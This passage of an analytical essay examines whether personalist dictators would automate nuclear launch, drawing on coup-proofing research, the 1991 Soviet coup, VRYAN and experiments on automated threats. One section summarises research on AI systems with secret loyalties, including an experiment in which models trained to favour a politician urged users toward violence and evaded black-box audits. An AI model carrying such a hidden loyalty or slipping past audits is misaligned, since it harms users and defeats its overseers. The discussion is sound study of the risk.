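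Better evidence that soldiers refuse orders comes from domestic repression. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, point out that autocrats have often failed to suppress their own populations because large numbers of troops would not shoot fellow citizens. Firing a missile at a foreign enemy is a different act, so this shows only that soldiers can disobey when a ruler most needs their obedience.

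Officers seem most likely to refuse to launch after a limited strike. Suppose a conventional attack kills Kim and leaves North Korea's cities standing. His officers would have the most to lose by firing, and the enemy could promise to spare those who held back. An enemy would also find this kind of attack most tempting, so the argument for a machine is strongest here. But a machine that launched only after detecting nuclear explosions would not respond to such an attack either. To cover it, Kim would have to accept looser launch conditions, such as conventional bombing combined with silence from his headquarters, which would make an accidental launch more likely.

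### Is a fixed rule delegation at all?

Narang and Arceneaux expect nearly every state to eventually give subordinates the ability to launch, but a state with a rule-based launch system may be an exception. The ruler chooses the circumstances, delay and targets in advance, so nobody else makes any decision at launch.

Delegation normally means giving a decision to someone who has discretion and may have interests of his own. A British submarine captain with a letter of last resort has discretion because he must determine whether its conditions apply and could still disobey. A rule-based system replaces the captain. Horowitz and colleagues consider it a weakness that such systems can only follow the rules they have, but a ruler who distrusts his officers may want one for that reason.

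A rule also has political advantages over a deputy. The ruler can tighten, loosen or cancel it without offending anyone, whereas a general who loses his launch authority learns that he is under suspicion, which could be dangerous for both of them. The ruler also doesn't have to name a successor, whereas India's prime minister does.

Horowitz and colleagues write that leaders who sent unmanned craft on patrol with nuclear weapons would have "effectively delegated the decision to start nuclear war" to communications links and onboard automation. No crew would have physical control of the weapons, and leaders might lose contact with the craft. An automated silo could not stray, as an American stealth drone did when it came down in Iran in 2011. But a ruler who relied on one would also have given up the chance to stop a launch once he was dead or out of contact.

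Even with a fixed rule, the ruler relies on others to establish the facts and to build the system he wants. He may intend it to respond to a nuclear attack, but it can only respond to what its sensors register, and if his headquarters goes silent, it cannot distinguish his death from a failed cable. He probably can't check the software and wiring, so he has to trust engineers to install what he approved. They might make a mistake, or one of them might deliberately change something.

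A fixed rule therefore lets the ruler keep the decision about whether to retaliate. Other people still determine whether his conditions apply and how the system works, but this gives them much less power than he would give a general. An AI system that judged the situation for itself would have discretion, even if it had no personal interest in the outcome, and could hold fire when the ruler would have wanted revenge. The three claims therefore do not apply equally to every kind of system.

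| | Released authority | Rule-based launch | Machine-judged launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could tamper with it in peacetime? | Technicians who run the release system | Technicians who maintain the sensors and software | Technicians, and anyone who can alter the training data |
| Could it fail to retaliate after a real attack? | Yes, if the officers refuse | Yes, if someone disables it or the attack does not fit the rule | Yes, if the system misreads the attack or judges that it should hold back |
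| Has the ruler delegated the decision? | Yes, to officers, but only once contact is lost | No, though he depends on others to make the rule work | Yes, to the AI system |

A ruler who mainly fears plots could settle for releasing launch authority to his officers. If he expects them to lose their nerve after his death, he would need a system that launches by itself, and a fixed rule would leave the least to anyone else's judgement.

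### Evidence from armed drones

Nuclear states rarely explain their launch arrangements, so direct evidence about these motives is scarce. Armed drones, which many governments have sought, offer an indirect test because they let a ruler use force with fewer soldiers. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann argue that autocrats can fly them from central locations, where the regime's most loyal people can directly supervise the operators. Fewer soldiers have to agree before the regime can use force against its own citizens. They quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2015 that authoritarian regimes that distrust people "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

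They add that this already seems to be happening, since research shows that autocratic leaders are especially likely to seek armed drones. The research supports Work's prediction less than this suggests. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones and found that both autocracies and democracies were more likely than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two, to develop armed drone programmes. Leaders of democracies seldom fear a coup, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that each kind of government has its own reasons for wanting drones. Countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were also more likely to seek them, and a country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would get the most sophisticated models.

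Timing creates another problem. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone*, tracked which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Regime type made no significant difference through 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue them and to obtain them, a change the researchers attribute to China starting to export drones. The United States had been reluctant to sell them, partly because of an international arrangement that restricts exports of missile technology. China's entry made drones easier to get mainly for non-democracies.

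Autocrats had plenty of reason to fear their armies before 2011, so distrust of soldiers cannot explain the change by itself. It may still have been one reason they wanted drones, which nobody would sell them until China did. The data fit other explanations equally well. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann also found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones, and a dictator might want them for prestige, to fight rebels, or because a neighbour had some.

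Another weakness is that both studies compare broad types of government, whereas the argument about launch concerns personalist rulers in particular. The master's thesis *An Analysis on Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles (UCAVs)* (Büyüksavaş, 2021) comes closer by dividing authoritarian regimes according to how personal and how military their leadership is. It found no statistically significant relationship between the type of authoritarian regime and the number of armed drones. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the figures come from governments' voluntary reports to the United Nations on imports and exports. These reports leave out drones that countries build for themselves, and buyers and sellers often report different numbers.

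Political scientists have also tested whether rulers who weaken their armies to prevent coups look for substitutes. In a comparison of countries worldwide from 1970 to 2001, rulers who had coup-proofed their armies turned more often to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to alliances, when they faced a foreign threat. The measures of coup-proofing included how widely a state divided its ground troops among separate organisations and whether the regime rested on a minority group.

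Some of the estimated effects are very large. In one comparison, a statistical model that held other characteristics at chosen values gave a predicted probability of possessing nuclear weapons of 98.4 per cent for minority regimes and 42.6 per cent for others. The real share of states with the bomb is tiny in both groups. Because there are so few nuclear states, a single case such as apartheid South Africa could strongly influence the result.

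This research supports Way and Weeks's finding that distrust of officers changes which weapons a ruler wants, but it doesn't show who fires them. The measure of divided ground forces excludes the people who maintain or deliver unconventional weapons, so that a weapons programme can't inflate it. These are the people a launch machine would replace. Saddam Hussein feared that a bigger army would endanger his regime, so he made up for his army's weakness against Iran with chemical weapons, but he still needed soldiers to use them.

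Armed drones have a similar limitation. Most have human operators, so buying them moves the soldier to a safer and more closely watched place without removing him. Drones are therefore a fair comparison for a nuclear force run by a few trusted agents, but a poor one for a system that launches with nobody left to give the order. When Libya's internationally recognised government bought Turkish armed drones in 2019 to fight off a rival army, Turkey sent pilots and trainers with them. A nuclear ruler could hardly let foreigners run his launch system, and no exporter sells one, so he would have to build it at home. He can try a drone in combat and lose only one aircraft if it fails, but he could never test a launch system in the war for which he built it.

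## Why might the same ruler refuse the machine?

A ruler who trusts nobody also has reasons to distrust a launch system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to ever give their most important decision to an AI. On this view, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping easily agreed in 2024 that AI should not decide on nuclear launches because neither would have considered letting it. The essay is mainly about elected leaders, but a dictator who overrules everyone around him is probably at least as confident.

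That confidence would stop him from giving a machine decisions he could make himself. It matters less for a system that acts only after he is dead. His harder problem is that such a system might act while he is still alive.

### Losing the option to wait

A nuclear weapon might destroy one of the ruler's bases and cut the cables to his bunker without killing him. He might then want to hold back his remaining missiles, bargain for a ceasefire, or surrender in exchange for his life. But if he had already armed a rule-based system, the explosion and the loss of communication could meet its conditions and trigger a launch. Even if he had died, a relative who inherited power might prefer to settle, and a launch would remove that choice too.

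He could reduce this danger by arming the system only in a crisis. In interviews that Horowitz and colleagues cite, former Soviet officers said Perimeter worked this way. Once it was active and had detected a nuclear explosion, it reportedly waited between about 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt before passing launch authority to duty officers. Former officers also said it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow their deaths. If the officers were right, such a system could make it easier for a living ruler to wait.

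A ruler could keep the system off in peacetime and turn it on in a crisis, but it would then give no protection against a surprise attack. He would have to recognise the crisis in time, which is also the weakness of conditional control. The system would be on when errors are most likely, while he is moving between bunkers and the enemy may be jamming his radios. Being able to cancel a launch would help little if the countdown started because he lost the communications link he needs to stop it.

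### When a coup looks like an attack

Plotters who arrest a ruler will probably cut his communications first, and so will an enemy trying to kill him. Senior Soviet officials cut Mikhail Gorbachev's communications when they tried to overthrow him in August 1991. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* reconstructs the events from the findings of Valentin Stepankov, the Russian prosecutor who investigated the plotters.

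On 18 August, Gorbachev was at his holiday house at Foros in Crimea. At 4:32 pm, the three duty officers nearby who looked after the briefcase holding his nuclear codes lost their links to him and to Moscow. After 5 pm Viktor Boldyrev, the duty officer at the General Staff in Moscow, noticed that he had lost contact with the briefcase. He asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. At 7:45 the next morning he heard that the cause was "a landslide". The connection returned only after the coup had failed and Gorbachev was back in Moscow, in the early hours of 22 August.

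Boldyrev could stay calm because the Soviet Union did not need Gorbachev to launch. The briefcase could send an authorisation, but military commanders held the separate codes that allowed the missiles to fire. A personalist ruler would try to avoid that arrangement. If Gorbachev had replaced it with a machine that treated an hour of his silence as proof of an attack, the coup would have started a nuclear war at about half past five, some fourteen hours before Boldyrev heard even a false explanation. Gorbachev was alive, and the enemy's retaliation might well have killed him.

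The best reply is that the machine could be built to launch only after both a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact. There was no nuclear explosion in August 1991, so such a system would have done nothing. By most accounts Perimeter had this condition and used light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect an explosion. It then checked for contact with the General Staff, which was working normally throughout the coup.

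A personalist ruler could copy the first check more easily than the second. If he fears that his general staff will arrest him, a signal from its headquarters does not show that he is safe or that he wants the system to hold fire. He would rather have the system check for a signal from himself or a few people he trusts. But one man can go silent for ordinary reasons, such as illness. A secret 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov was seriously ill in late 1983, when he was probably the only man in the country who could authorise nuclear use at a moment's notice.

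Requiring an explosion before the system can launch would stop it from deterring a coup, so the ruler has to choose between a system that threatens plotters and one that cannot mistake them for a foreign enemy.

### Custodians and intruders

The 1991 coup also shows how much power lies with people who would never fire a missile. A KGB general ordered the officers with Gorbachev's briefcase to stay where they were and keep quiet. General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, later said that he had changed the codes as a precaution while Gorbachev was detained, which made all three of the country's briefcases useless. Yet the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported just after the coup that some accounts from Moscow counted Moiseyev among its supporters. These accounts were unconfirmed, and Gorbachev denied them. For those few days, the safety of the arsenal depended partly on a general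 whose loyalty outsiders could not judge. According to the National Security Archive (2021), a group that publishes declassified records, the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about nuclear control during the detention, and the answer did not reassure him.

A launch machine would put its technicians, and whoever held the codes to arm and halt it, in a similar position. A general who won over a code-keeper could switch the system off before moving against the ruler, and a foreign government could try to bribe that code-keeper.

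The ruler could treat these custodians as he treats his army, splitting the codes between rival services and having each watch the other. This would make it harder for any one person to betray him, but it would also make a false alarm harder to stop, because two organisations that distrust each other would have to agree within minutes. Purges, another standard method of coup-proofing, would work badly. He can replace a suspect colonel, but if he jails the few engineers who understand the system, he may be unable to maintain it.

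Outsiders might also interfere from a distance. An enemy planning a decapitation strike would want to disable the system secretly, so that the ruler still believed he had a working deterrent. Someone who wanted a war between the two countries might try to trigger the system. Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that adversaries could use faked audio or video of senior leaders in a crisis. A convincing copy of the ruler's voice might persuade a technician to deactivate the system.

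Software can also fail without an attacker. Horowitz and colleagues describe how, in 2007, a software fault disabled the navigation and some of the communications on eight American F-22 fighters when they crossed the international date line. They consider error-free software unrealistic outside very narrow applications.

The ruler could protect the system from hacking by keeping it simple and disconnecting it from outside networks. A system with a short list of fixed rules and its own sensors would give a remote attacker few ways in. An intruder would then need help from someone with physical access, so the ruler's safety would again depend on the technicians.

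Another defence is to leave the last step to a person. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of five American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even, so the outcome depended on his hunch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, American crews of Patriot air defence missiles had the final say on firing, but they trusted mistaken signals from their automated radars and shot down two friendly aircraft. The ruler would also again depend on an officer who might refuse to fire.

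### Information that suits the ruler

A launch system with honest custodians and secure links might still act on bad information. The Soviet program VRYAN shows how this can happen when officials know what their leaders believe. PFIAB describes it as a KGB computer model that compared Soviet with American power, using about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. A unit of about 200 people kept it up to date, and the KGB reportedly sent its results monthly to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee.

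In the model, the United States had a fixed score of 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 and comfortably safe at 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the Politburo that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming attack, including blood drives. The London office therefore sent in a story about a local campaign for blood donors, and Moscow praised it as especially interesting. The office also took an account of a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow as a matter of strategic importance. By then most of its officers doubted the effort, but they kept sending anything they could find that might look like evidence. PFIAB calls the result a "self-reinforcing cycle",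 in which the leaders' fear produced more reports, which made them more afraid.

This is a warning about what could happen if such a program controlled a launch. VRYAN apparently had no connection to military plans, and PFIAB could not tell how far it influenced the Politburo. Much of its data concerned economic and military strength, so stories about blood donors may hardly have affected the score. American intelligence analysts had also judged in 1984 that Soviet talk of war was mostly propaganda, a view PFIAB rejected. The episode does establish that sceptical officers still supplied the system with information. They had less to fear from their superiors than officers would under a ruler who imprisons people for bringing unwelcome news.

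A launch rule that depends on physical measurements is less exposed to such distortion. An officer who wants to please his superiors can exaggerate the meaning of a blood drive, but seismic sensors can detect an explosion regardless of what he reports. A state without good sensors, as North Korea may be, would have to rely more on human reports. Officials would still choose the thresholds, and a frightened ruler might accept low ones. James Johnson, in his Modern War Institute essay that also discusses VRYAN, suggests that autocrats who believe their survival is at risk may interpret an adversary's intentions differently from democratic leaders.

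Flattery could also distort what the ruler hears about the system itself. An engineer who finds a serious fault may not report it, for fear that the ruler will treat it as sabotage.

### An AI system with a hidden loyalty

These problems would be worse if a machine judged when to launch. An AI system that interprets events needs much more information than a seismic sensor provides, which gives officials more opportunities to slant that information. There is also little data to train it on because few nuclear crises have occurred, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. They add that corrupted training data could skew a system's conclusions, and that the system's opacity would make the error hard to spot.

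Someone might deliberately corrupt the system. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought of how AI could help a few people seize power, describes AI systems with secret loyalties. Such a system would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI project, a government official or a foreign adversary could build in this loyalty during training. Auditors might miss it because they had weaker AI than the developer, or because the developer did not let them examine the training data. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty on by helping to build the next.

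A ruler who automated his launch system to avoid relying on disloyal generals could therefore still be betrayed. A rival or an enemy might tamper with the machine so that it passed every test but failed to launch after his death, when he could no longer discover the sabotage.

An experiment shows that simple versions of this are already possible. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an open language model to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. In other conversations they behaved like ordinary assistants. The trained behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations meant to provoke it, and hardly ever when the conversation concerned a different politician.

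They then tried to detect the loyalty using only prompts. Auditors who did not know the politician's name found nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger the behaviour. Once they knew the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 7 to 17 per cent of answers from the main models. That is two to five of the 30 answers in each test, which could be enough to raise the alarm. But when the researchers mixed the harmful training examples with a higher proportion of harmless ones, the same questions exposed the loyalty in at most one answer in 30.

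A suspicious ruler has one advantage over those auditors because he could test for the name of every rival he can think of. He could also have someone check the training data, which worked better in the experiments. An AI monitor picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, although it became less precise as the share fell. Both methods need checkers the ruler trusts. The models tested were also fairly small and encouraged bad behaviour in conversation, which is very different from controlling missiles.

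But Forethought also argues that even dictators currently depend on soldiers and officials, whose reluctance to follow illegal or immoral orders limits what any leader can do. It says sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to a single person, which would appeal to the same ruler. If he could be sure of that loyalty, he would have a delegate that judged the situation for him and had no ambitions of its own.

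Which of the two he got would depend on who controlled the training. The head of a technology company might supervise the work closely enough to know which he had. A head of state who cannot read the code would have to rely on whoever runs the project, and Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects are the most likely to insert a secret loyalty. A ruler can avoid this problem by choosing a fixed rule instead.

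### Retaliation cannot save a dead ruler

Even a launch system that worked perfectly would fire too late to save the ruler. Some rulers may want revenge for its own sake. Otherwise, retaliation after his death benefits him mainly because the prospect of it might deter an attack while he is alive. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automated nuclear threats are more credible because they reduce human control. An article in War on the Rocks makes the same case, though it notes that computers malfunction.

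This works only if the enemy knows about the system and believes it is real. Horowitz and colleagues compare automation to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing his steering wheel out of the window. But automation is mostly software, so it is hard to demonstrate before a war. A ruler who can't prove that he has it gives up his own freedom to back down and gains nothing in return.

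Details that convinced his enemies the system works might also show them how to disable it. He could announce that it exists and keep its workings secret, but then they might think he was bluffing. Perimeter was kept secret. A secret system can still calm a leader who is deciding whether to fire first, but it cannot deter enemies who don't know about it and have decided that an attack is safe.

### An illustrative comparison

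A ruler weighing these arguments has to compare three dangers: an enemy may kill him, the people who look after his weapons may turn on him, or his own forces may launch by mistake. The figures below, invented to illustrate the comparison, are the annual percentage chance that each event ends his regime.

| Arrangement | Decapitation | Custodians turn on him | False launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
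| Sole control | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.61 |
| Officers with advance orders | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Launch machine | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.60 |

Sole control gives an enemy more reason to attempt a decapitation strike, but it makes a mistaken launch very unlikely because only the ruler can order one. Giving officers advance orders makes such a strike less attractive, but it also gives them more power to use against the ruler. A machine deters slightly better than officers, who might lose their nerve, and fewer people can misuse it, but nobody may be there to stop a false launch. The chances of a decapitation strike, misuse and a mistaken launch are small enough here that adding them gives a fair approximation of the total risk.

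The officers are the least risky option here, by a narrow margin. The machine's risks other than false launch total 1.1 per cent, so it is less risky than the officers only if its false-launch risk is below 0.45 per cent a year.

Greater fear of a coup changes the ranking, but the direction of the change depends on whom the ruler fears. In the next table, officers are the custodians under the first two arrangements, and engineers and code-keepers are the custodians of the machine.

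| Arrangement | Starting total | Risk from officers doubles | Risk from officers and engineers doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole control | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Officers with advance orders | 1.55 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Launch machine | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The machine is the safest choice for a ruler who distrusts only his officers. If he distrusts his engineers just as much, he does better to keep the launch decision to himself and accept the risk that an enemy strike kills him before he can give the order. The argument that fear of a coup leads to automation therefore holds only for a ruler who believes that his technicians are more loyal than his soldiers, or less able to hurt him.

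The replies to the objections also change the totals. If the enemy doesn't know about the machine, the decapitation risk returns to 1.5 per cent and the machine's starting total rises to 2.2 per cent, the worst of the three. Arming it for only a tenth of the year might cut the false-launch risk from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent, if mistakes were equally likely at any time. The machine's total would then be lower than the officers' as long as its decapitation risk stayed below 1.3 per cent. But mistakes are probably more likely in a crisis, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

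Adding the risks also treats every way of losing power as equally bad. A coup might leave him alive in exile, while a false launch would probably bring nuclear retaliation on him and his country. If he counted a false launch as twice as bad as either of the other two risks, the machine's starting total would rise to 2.1, compared with 1.60 for the officers and 1.62 for sole control.

The machine's risk of a false launch is the most important figure and the hardest to check. A risk of 0.45 per cent a year means about one false launch every 220 years. To be 95 per cent confident that the true risk was lower, the ruler would need more than 660 years of operation without a false launch. He could accumulate those years faster by running several copies at once with no missiles attached, but he could not reproduce the conditions of a real nuclear crisis. He would have to accept an estimate from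 the engineers who built the system, and they would have a strong incentive to give him a low one.

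## Would an automated threat make adversaries back down?

The illustrative figures were based on the assumption that a machine would deter an attack slightly better than officers with advance orders, an idea with its reasoning in Cold War bargaining theory. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested the assumption on British politicians and members of the public, and found that automation made a nuclear threat somewhat more effective. But they told respondents that the automated system was real, and a ruler would struggle to convince an enemy of that.

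### Why giving up control can help

A state that carries out a nuclear threat against another nuclear state can expect retaliation, so its enemy may think it is bluffing. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, argued that such a threat can still work if the threatener does not fully control whether it is carried out. If a state says "I may attack," it is still free to choose, and its enemy can guess that it would rather not. "War may follow, and even I can't be sure of stopping it" is a stronger threat because war could happen without anyone choosing it. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance.

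Schelling's purest example was an imagined little black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and, on an unlucky spin, provokes total war. The owner sets it going, demonstrates it to the Russians, and tells them he cannot stop it until they meet his demands. The daily risk has to be small, because the box might go off before they have time to comply. Schelling thought the tactic might be safer the more automatic the box was, since the enemy would have less reason to hold out and test the owner's nerve.

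Tying one's hands works by making a response certain instead of leaving it to chance. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compared it to burning the bridge behind oneself, so that an enemy who expected his opponent to run away has to plan for one who can only fight. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he quoted his own line that power over an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself".

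An automated launch system could tie the ruler's hands because, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, a computer does not take into account that a launch would be ruinous unless someone programs it to. It could also malfunction, which adds an element of chance. Other ways of strengthening a threat, such as public warnings or putting missiles on high alert, still leave the final decision to a person.

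### The experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. All three use a scenario set in 2030, in which the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain must help defend as a NATO member.

*Out of the Loop*, an earlier draft by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), gives a full comparison of three versions of Putin's threat. In the ambiguous version, he warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the explicit version, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In the automated version, he added that an AI system would launch it as soon as Russia's early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft.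 Respondents who read either nuclear threat also learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed his order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public. Its wording specified that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people and left that wording out, because a real system might have an override. The third, in October 2024, used this milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament. Each member of the public read only one of the two nuclear threats. There were too few MPs to divide into groups, so they read both in random order.

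Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and the chance of a mistaken launch if NATO did not. They also indicated whether Britain should join in crossing it. The table compares responses to the automated threat with responses to the explicit threat that Putin controlled himself.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
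| Was the threat more believable? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Were people less willing to cross the line? | Yes | Not significantly, though the difference was in the expected direction | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did people expect more accidents? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed crossing the line when a computer controlled the launch, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin did. But 42 to 47 per cent supported crossing it, depending on which threat they had read.

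The MPs' answers do not fit the theory well. Automation is supposed to work by making a threat more believable, but MPs put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 per cent whether a computer or a human was in charge. The share willing to cross the line was still nine percentage points lower when a computer was in charge. In a sample of 117, that is only about ten people, so this result needs repeating.

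Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate of what a computer would do, since nobody can reason with one, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would forgive a retreat more easily if they could blame an unprecedented machine. The researchers did not ask MPs how confident they were, so the data don't show which explanation is right. If the second is right, automated threats would work best against elected governments, which need an excuse to give voters for backing down.

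Much of the gain also came from making the threat explicit, which can be done without automation. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of respondents thought a nuclear launch more likely than not after the ambiguous threat, and 56 per cent did after an explicit one, whether or not it was automated. Among MPs, the average estimate was 34.3 per cent for the ambiguous threat, 38.5 per cent for the explicit one and 39.1 per cent for the automated one.

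The threats' effect on MPs' willingness to back down depends on how it is measured. On a seven-point scale, the explicit threat moved MPs 0.39 points towards backing down, and automation moved them another 0.18. But in a count of MPs who would cross the line, the automated threat cut support for crossing it by 13.3 percentage points compared with the ambiguous threat, and automation accounted for about nine of those points.

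### What the threat costs

Members of the public saw Russia as more dangerous after reading either nuclear threat than after reading the ambiguous one. They were also more likely to want a significant increase in military spending and less likely to want Britain to give up its nuclear weapons. Automating the threat made no significant difference to these reactions, though Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to strengthen them. They suggest that opinion was already so hostile after any explicit threat that it could not get much more hostile.

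Leaders often hesitate to make explicit nuclear threats, so a ruler's realistic alternative to an automated threat may be an ambiguous one. Compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated threat has a political drawback because it leads the adversary to spend more on its military. A ruler might overlook this drawback, which would take effect slowly because higher spending takes years to produce weapons, while any benefit would come during the crisis.

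The fear of accidents might discourage a ruler from automating launch, but by Schelling's logic it should also frighten his enemy into backing down. Automation made the public more afraid of an accident, but not MPs, who put the chance of a mistaken launch at 26.3 per cent under Putin's control and 28.2 per cent under a computer's, a difference too small to be significant. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have assumed Russia would test such a system thoroughly. That assumption is too generous for any regime whose engineers are afraid to report faults.

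### A different threat from a dead hand

These experiments measure how the target of a threat reacts. They do not show whether a ruler would choose to make one, since he would also have to consider the risk of a false launch and the loss of his option to wait. The MPs were also responding to a hypothetical threat.

The threat in the scenario also differs from one a ruler would make if he feared decapitation. Putin is alive throughout and uses the machine to protect a conquest, and he could carry out the threat without it. Automation might matter more in a dead hand, a system meant to launch when the ruler no longer can. Schwartz and Horowitz leave this kind of deterrence to future research.

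Russia has a huge arsenal and once had the semi-automated Perimeter system, which may make the scenario easier to believe than it would be for a small nuclear state. But Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to Estonia, both of which should make its citizens less willing to give in. Some researchers count Putin as a personalist dictator, but he appears in every version of the threat, so the experiments can't show whether the type of regime makes a difference.

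### Proving that the machine exists

In a real crisis, the enemy's intelligence agencies might be unable to confirm an automated threat because, as Horowitz and colleagues noted, software is hard to display. A ruler could let his system launch an unarmed missile as a test, but this would show only that it can fire, not that he had switched it on or had no hidden way to stop it. Showing the enemy the source code would be more convincing, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, consider such disclosure highly unlikely. Schelling's black box worked only because its owner could demonstrate it. Schelling thought it would be hard to stop the Soviets from expecting America to reconsider and give them "one more chance".

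If saying that launch is automated can intimidate an enemy, a ruler also has a reason to say so when it isn't. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." His colleagues repeated the word "automatically." Schelling suspected that Khrushchev might not yet have had any missiles to fire at Washington.

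A ruler who falsely convinced enemies that he had an automated launch system would gain some of its benefits without the danger that it might start a war by mistake. The wish to coerce enemies is therefore a better reason to announce such a system than to build one. But spies or intercepted messages might expose the bluff, and enemies would then be less likely to believe his later claims.

Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a reasonable suspicion that the system exists might be enough to make the enemy consider backing down. How much suspicion alone would help is unknown, because their respondents were told that the system was real. If the effect shrank in proportion to belief, an enemy who thought there was a one-in-four chance that the machine existed would find the threat about 3 percentage points more credible, instead of 12.3. But doubt might itself be frightening, as it may have been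 for the MPs.

### Does a personalist ruler gain more?

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that claims of automation may be more believable from autocracies known to distrust their armed forces. An enemy can see why such a ruler would want automation, and few people around him could stop him from building it. They did not test this idea, and it conflicts with their observation that leaders are often unwilling to give up personal control.

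Whether an enemy would believe that a personalist ruler would carry out the threat is a separate question. Other governments can use their institutions to bind themselves. Schelling describes a 1949 Norwegian directive that told officers to mobilise if the country was attacked, even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false. In 1940 Swiss soldiers received similar instructions to regard any sign of surrender as enemy propaganda. These rules were credible only if soldiers would follow them over a later order from their leaders, and a personalist ruler takes care that nobody under him would do that. He can write automatic retaliation into law, as North Korea has done, but nobody could make him obey it.

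Public threats can also bind a leader if he would lose support at home by backing down, a loss political scientists call audience costs. Schwartz and Horowitz cite survey experiments in which Americans punished leaders for abandoning explicit nuclear threats but not ambiguous ones. They also cite research finding that audience costs exist in autocracies "to some extent". But autocracies vary widely, and a personalist ruler has few colleagues who could punish him for backing down, so his public threats should bind him less. On this reasoning, he has more to gain from a machine because it would constrain him in a way his institutions do not.

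But a personalist ruler also controls the machine. An enemy who doubts that any law can bind him has just as much reason to doubt that a computer can, since he could order his engineers to switch it off. He could not give that order if he were dead, so the automated threat would be most credible as a deterrent to a decapitation strike, which the experiments did not cover.

Schelling wrote that in anything but "a completely centralized dictatorship", several people with different values and information take part in a decision. This makes a government's behaviour in a crisis hard to predict and its threats more frightening. When one man decides everything, an enemy has only his judgement to assess, and may conclude that he would not risk his own destruction. A machine that might malfunction would restore some of the uncertainty.

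A ruler whose enemies already consider him reckless would gain less from an automated threat than one they consider cautious. Schelling observed that Hitler could scare other countries through his character alone. Putin's reputation may explain why automation made little difference to the MPs. They thought there was a 38.5 per cent chance that he would carry out his threat himself, and putting a computer in charge raised their estimate by less than one percentage point.

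## What have personalist rulers done with their most dangerous weapons?

Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Bashar al-Assad of Syria both had chemical weapons and good reason to fear a coup. Their choices offer the closest evidence of whether such a ruler would let anyone else fire his most dangerous weapons. Assad seems to have kept the important decisions at the top. Saddam, during the 1991 Gulf War, apparently gave some of his forces advance permission to launch chemical and biological missiles if a nuclear attack hit Baghdad. Neither ruler had a machine that could launch a missile by itself, so their choices cannot show whether such a ruler would prefer a machine to an officer.

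### Saddam's two fears

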